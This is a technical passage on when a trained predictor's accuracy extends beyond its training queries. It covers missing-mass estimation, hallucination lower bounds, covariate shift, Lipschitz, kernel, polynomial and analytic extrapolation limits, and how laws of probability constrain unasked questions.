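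If we hold out one of the n training draws, its query is new to a network trained on the other n − 1 exactly when that query appears once in the full set. This is true of every draw, so the share of draws whose query appears only once is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after n − 1 draws. One more draw makes almost no difference when n is large.

The estimate is accurate in absolute terms. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, and no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

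Relative accuracy is harder when the missing mass is small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator makes the ratio of estimate to truth approach 1 for every distribution, even with unlimited draws, so some assumption about the tail is necessary. For power-law tails with exponent α between 0 and 1, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the relative error after n draws cannot shrink faster than n^(−α/2), and that the Good–Turing estimate comes close to this rate.

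### Facts that appear only once

The missing mass is the probability that a new query from π is one the network has never seen. Whether the network gets such a query wrong depends on how much the other queries reveal about the answer. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers the worst case, in which they reveal nothing. A person's birthday is an arbitrary fact in this sense, because other people's birthdays don't help predict it. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, which follow from rules, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes the same distinction.

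Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive a prompt and may reply "I don't know". In their setting each prompt has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The N training examples contain correct answers and abstentions, with no errors. Let sr be the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. Then, with probability at least 99 per cent, the rate at which the trained model generates false answers satisfies

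err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. Specifically, δ is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues argue that training with log loss keeps δ small, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

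"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says in summary that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect at least 20 per cent of a base model's birthday answers to be false. (A base model has only learned to predict text, without later training to behave as an assistant.) But the theorem includes correction terms that weaken this guarantee. With a perfectly calibrated model and a million training examples, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7 per cent. With about a billion examples, this rises to 18.9 per cent.

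The bound is close to the best possible. The same theorem describes an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most sr + 13/√N. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of one-off facts. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6 per cent of the corpus, halved the rate of false statements in some cases. It also made the model's calibration and KL divergence worse, so a model can make fewer false statements without having a lower loss.

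Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no prompts and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under the framework's basic assumptions, the original bound becomes empty once the corpus is large enough, but Das and Srivastava show that more data still could not eliminate false statements. They prove, under the same assumptions and without requiring calibration, that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false ones. A model can avoid this by only repeating its training data.

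Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make no false statements. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor substitute for a database of titles.

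A yes/no predictor can give the right probability for an arbitrary fact it has never seen. If the data contain no information about a woman's birthday, the target posterior for "she was born on 3 May" is about 1/365, and a network that gives this probability matches P_n exactly. A model that has to state one date, however, will usually state a false one. The theorem is therefore about gaps in the data D_n, which would remain even if the network approximated P_n perfectly. An amortized network can also miss a target that the data and prior do determine. A high share of one-off training queries means that the network often has to generalize, but this share doesn't measure how often the network does so badly.

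### From training queries to deployment queries

All these guarantees weight errors by π, while a user's experience depends on λ. As long as λ gives no probability to queries outside the support of π, a change of weights connects the two:

Σ λ(q) KL(q) = Σ [λ(q)/π(q)] · π(q) KL(q) ≤ B · ε

Here B is the largest value of the density ratio λ(q)/π(q). If no query is more than ten times as common in deployment as in training, the average KL divergence in deployment is at most 10ε.

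The ratio can easily be much larger. If training uses uniformly random masks, B is about 5,000 for the user who knows only one or two of 20 variables, even if the questions otherwise follow the training distribution. An excess loss of 0.0001 in training then allows an average excess loss of up to 0.5 nats in deployment. By Pinsker's inequality, this limits the average error only to 0.5, which is a very weak guarantee.

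Once λ puts any probability outside the support, no multiple of ε bounds the average. The network could answer 0 to an off-support query with a target of 0.3, which would make the average KL divergence infinite. Measuring the error as |p − a| limits how much such queries can add to the average, because this distance never exceeds 1. If 2 per cent of deployment queries are off-support, they add at most 0.02 to the average error, though the error on each of them can still be large.

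A trainer who can sample from λ can easily remedy this by adding some of those samples to training. If a tenth of the training queries come from λ, then π(q) is at least λ(q)/10 for every query q, and B is at most 10. But the trainer has to know in advance what users will ask.

Otherwise the worst-case ratio may be too pessimistic, because a few queries can make it enormous. One alternative is the average squared ratio under training, V² = Σ π(q) [λ(q)/π(q)]². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with Pinsker's, gives

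average error in deployment ≤ √(V² ε / 2)

Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 comes from a group that is a million times as common in deployment as in training, and the rest match training closely. Then B is a million, which makes the bound based on it useless, but V² is only about 101. For ε = 0.0001, the average error in deployment is therefore at most 0.071. The model's answers for the rare group may still be entirely wrong, because the group contributes so little to the average.

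Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The questions change between training and deployment, but the correct answers stay the same. Their results start from the number of training samples n rather than from a given excess loss. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analyze kernel ridge regression, which fits a function to data while penalizing roughness. For a model with D free dimensions and a density ratio of at most B, their bound on the mean squared error in deployment grows as BD/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the shift in effect divides the sample size by B.

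They also cover the case where the ratio is unbounded and only V² is finite. The method then weights each training sample by its density ratio, truncating the largest weights so that a few samples don't dominate. The error is of order V²D/n up to logarithms, compared with √(V²D/n) in earlier work. With V² = 101, D = 10 and a million samples, these are about 0.001 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

When the training and query distributions match, a standard approach is to pick the best-fitting function within a fixed limit on roughness. Ma and colleagues prove that this can be strictly worse than kernel ridge regression when the query distribution changes. Simpler models may not need a different method under shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues for ordinary, unweighted maximum likelihood when the model family has a fixed number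 of parameters and includes the true conditional distribution.

Reweighting also requires the ratio itself. The trainer of an amortized network usually chooses π and so can sample from it, but has to learn about λ from records of use. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) obtains near-optimal rates for estimating an unbounded ratio and identifies the ratio's tail as crucial for controlling the error after the shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses truncated estimates of the ratio as weights. Its regression rates are near-optimal under certain smoothness conditions, provided the number of unlabeled queries grows fast enough relative to the number of labeled ones.

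Even V² can be infinite, and a more recent approach copes with that. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, averages a power of the inverse training density over deployment queries:

T(γ) = average of p(x)^(−γ) over x drawn from λ

where p is the density of π. This "transfer function" is large when deployment often visits regions that training rarely does. Let γ* be the point up to which T(γ) stays finite. With training samples alone, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−r), where r is the smaller of γ* and 2β/(2β + d). Here d is the number of input dimensions, and β, at most 1, describes how smooth the true function is. The paper also proves lower bounds for the worst case that match these rates up to logarithmic factors.

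For example, suppose a network has to estimate what fraction of a town's houses a flood damages, given the size of the flood. Sizes start at 1, and the chance that a flood exceeds size x is 1/x² in training and 1/x in deployment. A flood above size 100 therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance in training and a 1 in 100 chance in deployment. The density ratio is x/2, which has no upper limit, and V² is infinite, but the transfer function is finite for γ below 1/3.

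With β = 1 and one input, the exponent is 2/3 if deployment matches training and 1/3 after the shift. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million training samples would give a mean squared error of about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Reaching 0.0001 after the shift would take a trillion training samples. Under the same theory, deployment samples have an exponent of 1/2 here, so 10,000 of them would give about the same error as a million training samples. In other configurations, the two kinds of sample together give a lower error than either would alone.

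The theorem applies to a measured quantity with independent noise, so it does not strictly cover yes/no outcomes. It also assumes that damage changes at a limited rate as floods get larger. The estimator relies on this assumption when it predicts the damage from a flood size missing from the data by averaging the damage from the floods closest in size.

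## Smoothness and functional form as ways to extend the guarantee

A limit on how fast the target can change from one query to the next is also useful outside the support of π, where there is no training data. The target's value at the edge of the support then limits its value just beyond the edge.

Suppose that the target p and the network q belong to the same class of functions and agree on every query in the support. At an outside query, the network's error is then at most the largest disagreement between any two members of the class that agree on the support. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the "extrapolation uncertainty" of a class as the largest such disagreement within a distance δ of the support. This uncertainty is practically 1 at any positive distance for the class of all continuous predictors, as the seed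 example showed, but it can be smaller for narrower classes.

The network and the target must both belong to the class for the guarantee to extend. They can still disagree if the target changes slowly but the network is steep, like the one in the seed example that climbs to 0.998 at 41 degrees, or if the network changes slowly but the target jumps at 40.5 degrees. A designer can restrict the network through its architecture, but the target's smoothness depends on the prior and the data that define it.

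### A limit on how fast answers change

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two queries never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Let x be a query outside the support, and let s be the nearest query in the support, at distance d. If p and q are both Lipschitz with constant L and agree at s, then

|p(x) − q(x)| ≤ |p(x) − p(s)| + |p(s) − q(s)| + |q(s) − q(x)| ≤ Ld + 0 + Ld = 2Ld

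In the seed example, distance is measured in units of ten degrees and L = 0.5, so the chance of germination changes by at most 5 percentage points per degree. At 42 degrees, d is 0.2 and the network's answer differs from the target by at most 0.2. At 50 degrees, d is 1 and the bound is 1, which is vacuous because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the two functions have different constants, the sum of the constants replaces 2L. A network ten times as steep as the target would make the bound vacuous less than two degrees outside the training range.

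The data also put limits on the target itself. If the target is 0.3 at 40 degrees, it must lie between 0.2 and 0.4 at 42 degrees. No argument from the same assumption can narrow this range, because the McShane–Whitney extensions reach both ends of it:

Highest: U(x) = min over s in the support of [p(s) + L·distance(x, s)]

Lowest: V(x) = max over s in the support of [p(s) − L·distance(x, s)]

Each bracket in the first line changes by at most L per unit of distance, so their minimum does too. At a query in the support, the bracket for that query itself equals p, and the other brackets cannot be smaller because p is Lipschitz. So U agrees with p on the support. Any other Lipschitz extension must lie below every bracket and hence below U. The same reasoning with the signs reversed works for V. (Cutting the functions off at 0 and 1 keeps them valid probabilities and does not make them steeper.)

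If the target is V and the network is U, the error at 42 degrees is exactly 0.2, even though both functions satisfy the assumption and the training loss is at its minimum. The lower extension reaches 0 at 46 degrees and the upper one reaches 1 at 54, so from 54 degrees on the assumption allows any answer.

*Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the two extensions to measure how strongly the data constrain a query. This can be more informative than the distance to the nearest training query. Suppose training leaves out the temperatures between 20 and 24 degrees, and the target is 0.3 at 20 and 0.5 at 24. The target must then rise at the maximum rate throughout the interval, so its value at 22 must be 0.4. The gap at 22 is therefore zero, even though the nearest training temperature is two degrees away, as it is for a query at 42.

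Perfect agreement on the support is too much to ask of a real network. Suppose the network misses the target by η at 40 degrees. The difference between the two functions can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance, so the network must also be wrong at nearby temperatures inside the training range. Adding up the squared errors there and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

η ≤ (3Lε/ρ)^(1/3)

where ρ is the training density near the edge, here 0.2 per ten degrees. For an excess loss of 0.0001, η is at most 0.091, and the error at 42 degrees is at most 0.291. More training can shrink the 0.091, though slowly, since halving it takes an eightfold reduction in the excess loss. The remaining 0.2 does not shrink at all.

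A similar bound holds for averages. The average error in deployment is at most the average error in training plus (L_p + L_q)·W, where W is the smallest average distance the training queries would have to move to turn their distribution into the deployment distribution. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such bounds are meaningful only for small shifts, and that the penalty grows with the number of input variables. If a single input variable ranges uniformly from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1.1 in deployment, W is 0.05. With a hundred such variables, W is more than 0.5.

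### Kernels and function norms

Kernel methods measure the size and roughness of a whole function, whereas a Lipschitz constant describes only its steepest point. A kernel K(x, x′) specifies how closely the function's values at two queries should be related. It determines a space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm ‖f‖ that is larger for functions that vary more between queries whose values K relates closely.

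The same kernel defines a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of queries are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on noise-free data gives a posterior mean m(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x). If the true function f belongs to the RKHS, then

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · σ(x)

*A probabilistic Taylor expansion with Gaussian processes* (2021) writes out this inequality in a proof, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains it. At each query x, σ(x) is the largest error the interpolation can make over all functions with norm at most 1. Numerical analysts call σ the power function.

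This bounds the error of the kernel method's answer. If a network agrees with the target on the support and both functions have norm at most B, their difference is zero on the support and has norm at most 2B, so they differ by at most 2Bσ(x) at x. This is twice the kernel method's bound, the same doubling as in the Lipschitz case.

Suppose the kernel is K(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|), with temperature again in tens of degrees and exact values known from −10 to 40 degrees. Then only the nearest endpoint matters for a query outside the interval, and σ = √(1 − e^(−2d)), where d is the distance to that endpoint in tens of degrees. So σ is 0.57 at 42 degrees and 0.93 at 50. For a function of norm 0.5, the kernel method's error is therefore at most 0.29 at 42 degrees and 0.46 at 50.

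We can compute σ because it depends only on the kernel and on where the data are. But *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2024) notes that f is unknown, so people usually replace its norm with an assumed upper bound B. If the true norm is ten times B, the reported error bound is ten times too small, and σ is the same whether or not B is large enough.

The inequality also requires f to lie in the kernel's RKHS. Otherwise f has no finite norm, and the inequality gives no bound. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020), the norm of the interpolant then tends to infinity as the data points become denser, which may serve as a warning. But this happens only as data accumulate, and all the data come from inside the support. *Posterior Contraction Rates for Matérn Gaussian Processes on Riemannian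 Manifolds* (2023) examines the worst-case error under a mismatched kernel and uses approximations, because the required norm is unlikely to be computable exactly.

A Bayesian cannot justify the norm bound by taking the Gaussian process itself as the prior, because random draws from a Gaussian process are rougher than the functions in the RKHS of the same kernel. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) shows a draw next to an RKHS function and notes that the draw does not belong to the space. For the usual infinite-dimensional kernels, the prior gives probability zero to the functions that the inequality covers. The posterior standard deviation still measures the spread of plausible values under the prior, but it is no longer a worst-case guarantee.

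Choosing a kernel can also mean making a very strong assumption without noticing. The functions in the RKHS of the popular squared-exponential kernel, e^(−|x − x′|²/2), are so smooth that their exact values on any interval determine them everywhere. With complete noise-free data from −10 to 40 degrees, σ would be zero at 400 degrees.

### A fixed formula

Parametric models make an equally strong assumption openly. Suppose the log-odds of a plant's survival are a straight line in the dose x of fertilizer:

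ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bx

If the chance of survival is 0.5 with no fertilizer, then a = 0. If it is 0.731 at a dose of 1, then b = 1. At a dose of 5 the chance must therefore be 1/(1 + e^(−5)), or 0.993. The two training queries determine the answer at every other dose, however large. Small errors in training also have little effect on the result. A network in the same family that gave 0.70 instead of 0.731 at a dose of 1 would still give 0.986 at a dose of 5.

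But too much fertilizer kills plants. Suppose the true log-odds are 1.5x − 0.5x². This curve also gives 0.5 and 0.731 at the two training doses, but it peaks at a dose of 1.5 and then falls. At a dose of 5, the chance of survival is 0.007. The straight-line model still predicts 0.993, because no other function in its family fits the data.

Training on every dose between 0 and 1 would barely reveal the problem. The best straight line for the log-odds has an excess loss of only about 0.00016 over that range and gives about 0.994 at a dose of 5. A trainer with unlimited data could detect the curvature, but an imperfectly trained network in the right family could have the same excess loss.

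*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares a sine wave with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. The paper also states that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree to any chosen tolerance inside the window and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Giving the model sin x and cos x as inputs makes every later cycle look like the training window, which helps if the process is periodic.

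### Polynomials and small errors

A designer who doesn't want to assume that the log-odds are linear could allow any polynomial of degree up to 10. Exact agreement on an interval would still determine the polynomial everywhere. The difference between two such polynomials is itself a polynomial of degree at most 10, so it has at most 10 zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Two polynomials that agree at eleven points, or on an interval, must therefore be identical.

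Approximate agreement is far less useful. The Chebyshev polynomial T_n is the function cos(n arccos x) on the interval from −1 to 1, so it stays between −1 and 1 there. Outside the interval it can be computed from T_(n+1)(x) = 2x·T_n(x) − T_(n−1)(x), starting from T_0 = 1 and T_1 = x. At x = 2, the sequence runs 1, 2, 7, 26, 97 and reaches 262,087 at degree 10. Of all polynomials of degree at most 10 that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval, T_10 is the largest at x = 2. If a network's log-odds are within 0.001 of the target's on the whole interval, its error outside can therefore be as large as:

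| Degree | Error at x = 1.1 | Error at x = 1.5 | Error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 7.6 | 262 |

An error of 262 in the log-odds would turn practically any probability into 0 or 1. A degree-10 model would have to be accurate to within 0.0000004 throughout the interval to keep the error at x = 2 below 0.1.

The polynomial bound does have one advantage over the Lipschitz bound. It multiplies the training error instead of adding a penalty to it, so enough training can in principle make the error at x = 2 as small as one likes. Adcock and colleagues state this for any model class in terms of a constant Δ, the largest possible ratio between the difference of two models outside the support and their root-mean-square difference in training. For polynomials of degree n trained on [−1, 1] and used on [−ω, ω],

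Δ ≤ n·(ω + √(ω² − 1))^n

With n = 10 and ω = 2, this is about 5 million. If the target is not in the class, the bound also includes the best approximation's error inside the training range, multiplied by Δ, and its error outside that range.

This approach works even when no deployment query lies in the training support, which is why the density ratio is the wrong thing to look at for polynomials. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, prove that if f is a polynomial of degree n in any number of real variables,

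average of |f| under λ ≤ (2Cn)^n · R_λ · R_π^n · average of |f| under π

Here f would be the difference between the network and the target, and C is an absolute constant. R_λ and R_π are the largest density ratios of λ and π to a third distribution that covers both. This bridging distribution must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution or a uniform distribution on an interval.

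If training queries lie between 0 and 1 and deployment queries between 2 and 3, a uniform distribution from 0 to 3 can serve as the bridge. Both ratios are then 3, and they contribute 3^(n+1) to the factor, which is 9 for a straight line and 177,147 for degree 10. The proof uses the fact that a low-degree polynomial that stays close to zero over a sizeable region must be small everywhere. *A Statistical Taylor Theorem and Extrapolation of Truncated Densities* (2021) had used the same property to extend a probability density beyond the region the samples came from.

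Kalavasis and colleagues also argue that no such theorem can hold for neural networks in general, and they illustrate this with a network of ReLU units that fails outside its training square on a function that a degree-20 polynomial continues well. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

### Analytic functions

Analytic functions are a much broader class than polynomials of fixed degree, since they only have to equal a convergent power series near each point. The identity theorem still guarantees that if two analytic functions agree on an interval, they agree throughout any connected region that contains the interval and on which both are analytic. *ANGLE* (2026), a paper on predicting angles, uses this theorem to show that certain models can extrapolate.

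A network made of tanh or sigmoid units is analytic in its numerical inputs. If the target is also analytic, and the network matches it exactly on the training interval, then the two must agree at every temperature. So if the target is analytic and the network reached the objective's exact minimum, the objective would also determine every answer outside the training interval.

This conclusion fails if there is any error on the interval. In *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, Trefethen (2019) proves that knowing an analytic function to within ε on such a set implies no bound on its value at any point outside the set, however small ε is. He proves this by constructing a polynomial that is smaller than ε throughout the set and takes any desired value at the outside point.

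The difference between the two functions can again be bounded if we also assume that it is at most 1 throughout a region of the complex plane. If the difference is at most ε on the original set, then at a point z in the region it is at most ε^α(z), where α(z) is between 0 and 1. As Trefethen describes it, a function known to k digits on the original set is known to α(z)·k digits at z. If the original set is a disk of radius 1 and the region is a disk of radius 4 with the same center, the function is known to k/2 digits at radius 2.

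Far more accuracy is lost in a long thin region. If a strip extends one unit to each side of its centerline and the function is known across one end, the number of accurate digits falls exponentially with distance along the strip. Getting 3 digits at a distance of 2π requires 45,000 digits at the start. Moving along the strip in small steps, with a new Taylor series at each, loses even more accuracy, dividing the number of digits by about 26 million over the same distance.

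The boundedness assumption applies to complex inputs as well as real ones, so it is restrictive even for probabilities, which never exceed 1 on real inputs. For example, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) lies between 0 and 1 for every real x, but it is infinite at x = iπ/k. As k increases, the function becomes steeper and this point moves closer to the real line, so the region on which the function is bounded becomes thinner. The assumption therefore limits steepness, much as a Lipschitz constant does.

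Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, treat the case closest to a training interval, in which a function is known to within ε at equally spaced points from −1 to 1. They assume that it is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, whose size they describe by a number ρ, the sum of its two semi-axes. The error at a point x outside the interval then shrinks like ε^α(x), apart from constants and logarithmic factors, with

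α(x) = 1 − ln(x + √(x² − 1)) / ln ρ

One of the paper's examples is 1/(1 + x²), which is smooth for real x but infinite at x = i. As a result, ρ is about 2.41 and the guarantee ends at x = 1.41. If the interval represents temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees, x = 1.41 corresponds to about 50 degrees. The table shows ε^α(x), ignoring the constants.

| Accuracy on the interval | x = 1.1 (42.5 degrees) | x = 1.2 (45 degrees) | x = 1.3 (47.5 degrees) |
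|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Demanet and Townsend prove that no other method, linear or nonlinear, can do asymptotically better. Once the sample points are close enough together, adding more helps if the errors are random and independent, because they average out, but not if the errors can follow any pattern within ε. A trained network's approximation error is more like a fixed pattern than independent noise, so the second case seems to be the relevant one.

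Adcock and colleagues get much better rates for functions of very many variables. The functions must be analytic and bounded on a suitable complex region, and must become smoother from one variable to the next. Training draws each variable uniformly from −1 to 1, and deployment may use any distribution on a larger box, even one entirely outside the training range. With m samples, the largest error in deployment shrinks roughly as m^(1 − 1/s), where s is between 0 and 1 and a smaller s requires a smoother function. For s = 1/2, this is 1/m up to logarithmic factors. Accuracy in such problems improves only at a power-law rate even inside the training range, so stable extrapolation need not slow the improvement much, which they call a blessing of high dimensionality.

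Errors in the training values add a term proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by log²(m), where m is the number of samples. If every value is off by the same amount e, the term is e√m/log²(m), or about 5e for a million samples and 29e for a hundred million, ignoring constants. The guarantee also applies only to polynomials and to tanh networks built to imitate them. Adcock and colleagues say that these networks perform no better than the polynomials, differ from those used in practice, and depend on a strong smoothness assumption.

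### Distance between sentences

With numerical queries, a trainer can often avoid these difficulties by widening the training range. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) recommends this for networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model, on the grounds that networks interpolate well and extrapolate poorly. A trainer can't cover natural language in the same way, and it is unclear what would count as a small step outside the training queries.

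Cen and colleagues' definition of extrapolation uncertainty needs a distance between pieces of text. They suggest the Hamming distance as one option, which counts the positions at which two token strings differ. "It is now raining" and "It is not raining" differ in one word. If the target is 0.01 for one, it should be about 0.99 for the other, so the target's Lipschitz constant must be at least 0.98 per word. The bound 2Ld is then at least 1.96 at a distance of one word. The bound is vacuous at that distance for any constant of 0.5 or more, because it is then at least 1 and probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

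Counting insertions and deletions instead of mismatched positions doesn't help, because adding "not" to a sentence is also a single edit. Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, since "Rain fell last night" and "There was some overnight precipitation" share no words but should receive nearly the same answer.

The low-degree assumption fails in a similar way on yes/no inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues code each input as −1 or 1 and consider the function x₁ + 1, which has degree 1. If training includes only inputs with x₁ = −1, the function is zero on all of them, but it equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1. A variable can't stay fixed like this when the inputs are real-valued and the training region has positive volume.

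Suppose such a variable records whether a sentence contains "not", and no training sentence does. Kalavasis and colleagues restate an earlier result about simple linear networks trained on inputs with one variable held fixed. From a sufficiently small random starting point, the training loss goes to zero while the learned coefficient on the fixed variable stays close to zero. The network puts that variable's effect into its constant term, so adding "not" to a sentence would barely change its answer. The paper's own transfer bound for yes/no inputs rules out cases like this by requiring that no single variable have much influence on the error.

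A learned representation might supply a better distance. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and training could in principle place paraphrases close together and negations far apart. The network's answer changes smoothly with those numbers almost automatically, since its later layers have finite weights. The guarantee also needs the target to change smoothly with them:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · distance between the representations of x and x′

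The network must give the same answer to any two queries with the same representation. If their targets differ, the condition fails for every L. A trainer can check the condition on pairs of training queries, but the guarantee also depends on it holding for pairs that include an off-support query, whose correct answer is unknown. Defining the distance between two queries as the difference between their targets would satisfy the condition, but computing that distance would require the answers.

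Cen and colleagues build smoothness into the model. Before predicting the next word, their system randomly alters the text so far, for example by inserting synonyms. If the altered versions of an unfamiliar text have the same distribution as those of a training text, all models of this type that agree on the training texts also agree on the unfamiliar one. This removes the extrapolation uncertainty, but the models may all be wrong. For example, when such a text is a training text with "not" added, the models give both texts the same answer.

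The same conflict appears if the system replaces each input word with a random one with probability β. Changing one word of the input then changes the predicted probabilities by at most 1 − β, and two models that agree in training differ by at most 2(1 − β) on a text one word away from a training text. For that limit to be 0.2, β has to be 0.9. One word can then change a model's answer by at most 0.1, so the model could not go from 0.01 to 0.99 in response to a single "not". The target would lie outside the model class, and agreement between the models would not be evidence of their accuracy.

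The paper's experiments offer some indirect support for smoothness between neighboring texts. Models were trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles, then scored on how closely their generated text resembled human writing (higher is better). For a model with 125 million parameters, randomly inserting synonyms raised the score on general web text from 0.44 to 0.56. On Reddit stories, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.13, a change smaller than the largest standard error reported. These scores measure the style and content of whole passages, so a model could improve on them and still treat a statement and its negation alike.

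Better evidence exists where someone already knows the right representation. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), a study of feedforward and graph networks, trained a network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity. It gave the network inputs that already contained the inverse-square law, which left only a linear function to learn and improved predictions for unseen masses and distances. No comparable formula exists for the meaning of sentences in general. Negation is an exception, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one however far apart their representations are.

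## Using the laws of probability to constrain questions never asked

A trainer who scores a network only on whether it rained last night can use the negation rule to work out the probability that it stayed dry. Other laws of probability also link answers, including answers to queries outside the support of π.

Suppose a train leaves late on 40 per cent of days. One passenger misses her connection half the time when the train is late and one time in ten when it isn't. If A is a late train and B a missed connection, then P(A) = 0.4, P(B | A) = 0.5 and P(B | not A) = 0.1. It follows that

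P(B) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(A | B) = 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.26 = 0.77

Three answers determine two more. Whether a trained predictor actually gives those two depends on how its designer built it.

### One joint distribution or many separate answers

One option is a single normalized joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of events so that they add up to one. Here the combinations are late and missed (0.2), late and caught (0.2), on time and missed (0.06), and on time and caught (0.54). The predictor answers any query by adding entries and dividing. If it trains with log loss on records of whole days, only these four numbers minimize the loss. It will then answer 0.77 for P(A | B), the probability of late given missed, even if that question never came up in training.

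The other option is a network that takes each query separately and returns a number. Scientist AI's predictor works this way, and Bengio and colleagues describe its fast answers as potentially incoherent. If training scores only P(A), P(B | A) and P(B | not A), a network at the exact minimum can still answer 0.02 for P(A | B) and 0.9 for P(B), although no joint distribution allows these answers together.

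The joint model keeps its advantage when training is imperfect. Let ε be its excess loss on whole records. KL divergence splits into a part for the context x and a part for y given x, and neither part is negative, so

P(x) · KL(P(y | x) ‖ Q(y | x)) ≤ ε

This is the earlier bound for rare queries with P(x) in place of the query's share of training. Unlike those shares, the probabilities of different contexts can add up to more than one, because a single record can match many contexts. Suppose the target is 20 independent fair coins. Any particular results for seven of the coins have probability 1/128, so with ε = 0.0001 the error on any other coin given those results is at most 0.08. The same limit covers all of the roughly 173 million queries about one coin given up to seven others. If each query were scored separately with the same ε, at most 200 queries could have a guaranteed error of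 0.1 or less.

An excess loss of 0.0001 is harder to reach for whole records than for single questions, and using the joint model can also take a lot of memory or computation. A table for 20 yes/no variables has about a million entries, and each additional variable doubles that number. A designer can avoid the table by multiplying predictions made in a fixed order, P(first) · P(second | first) and so on, as language models do with tokens. The product is automatically normalized. But a question that reverses the order, such as what the first token was given the last, still requires a sum over all the possible tokens in between, which amortized networks are designed to avoid.

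The joint model also doesn't help much with improbable contexts. The bound weakens as P(x) shrinks, as it did for rare queries, and a context of probability zero still has no answer to recover.

### How far coherence narrows an answer

A set of answers is coherent if some joint distribution could produce all of them. Coherence usually leaves a range of possible values for an unasked question, though in the train example it left only one for P(A | B).

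Suppose that one late day in ten involves a signal fault, C, so P(C | A) = 0.1. What is the chance of a missed connection on a late day with a signal fault? Among late days, the share with both a fault and a missed connection can't exceed the smaller of 0.5 and 0.1, and can't fall below 0.5 + 0.1 − 1, which is negative. It therefore lies between 0 and 0.1. Dividing by P(C | A) gives

0 ≤ P(B | A and C) ≤ 1

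so the two known answers say nothing about the new one. Now let C be that the conductor announces the delay, which happens on 80 per cent of late days. The share of late days with both an announcement and a missed connection is between 0.3 and 0.5, so P(B | A and C) is between 0.375 and 0.625.

| P(C given A) | Lowest P(B given A and C) | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
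| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | 0.474 | 0.526 |

The range is narrow only when the added condition was already likely. Coherence with the answer for ordinary late days therefore does little to constrain answers about surprising circumstances, which training is also likely to have missed.

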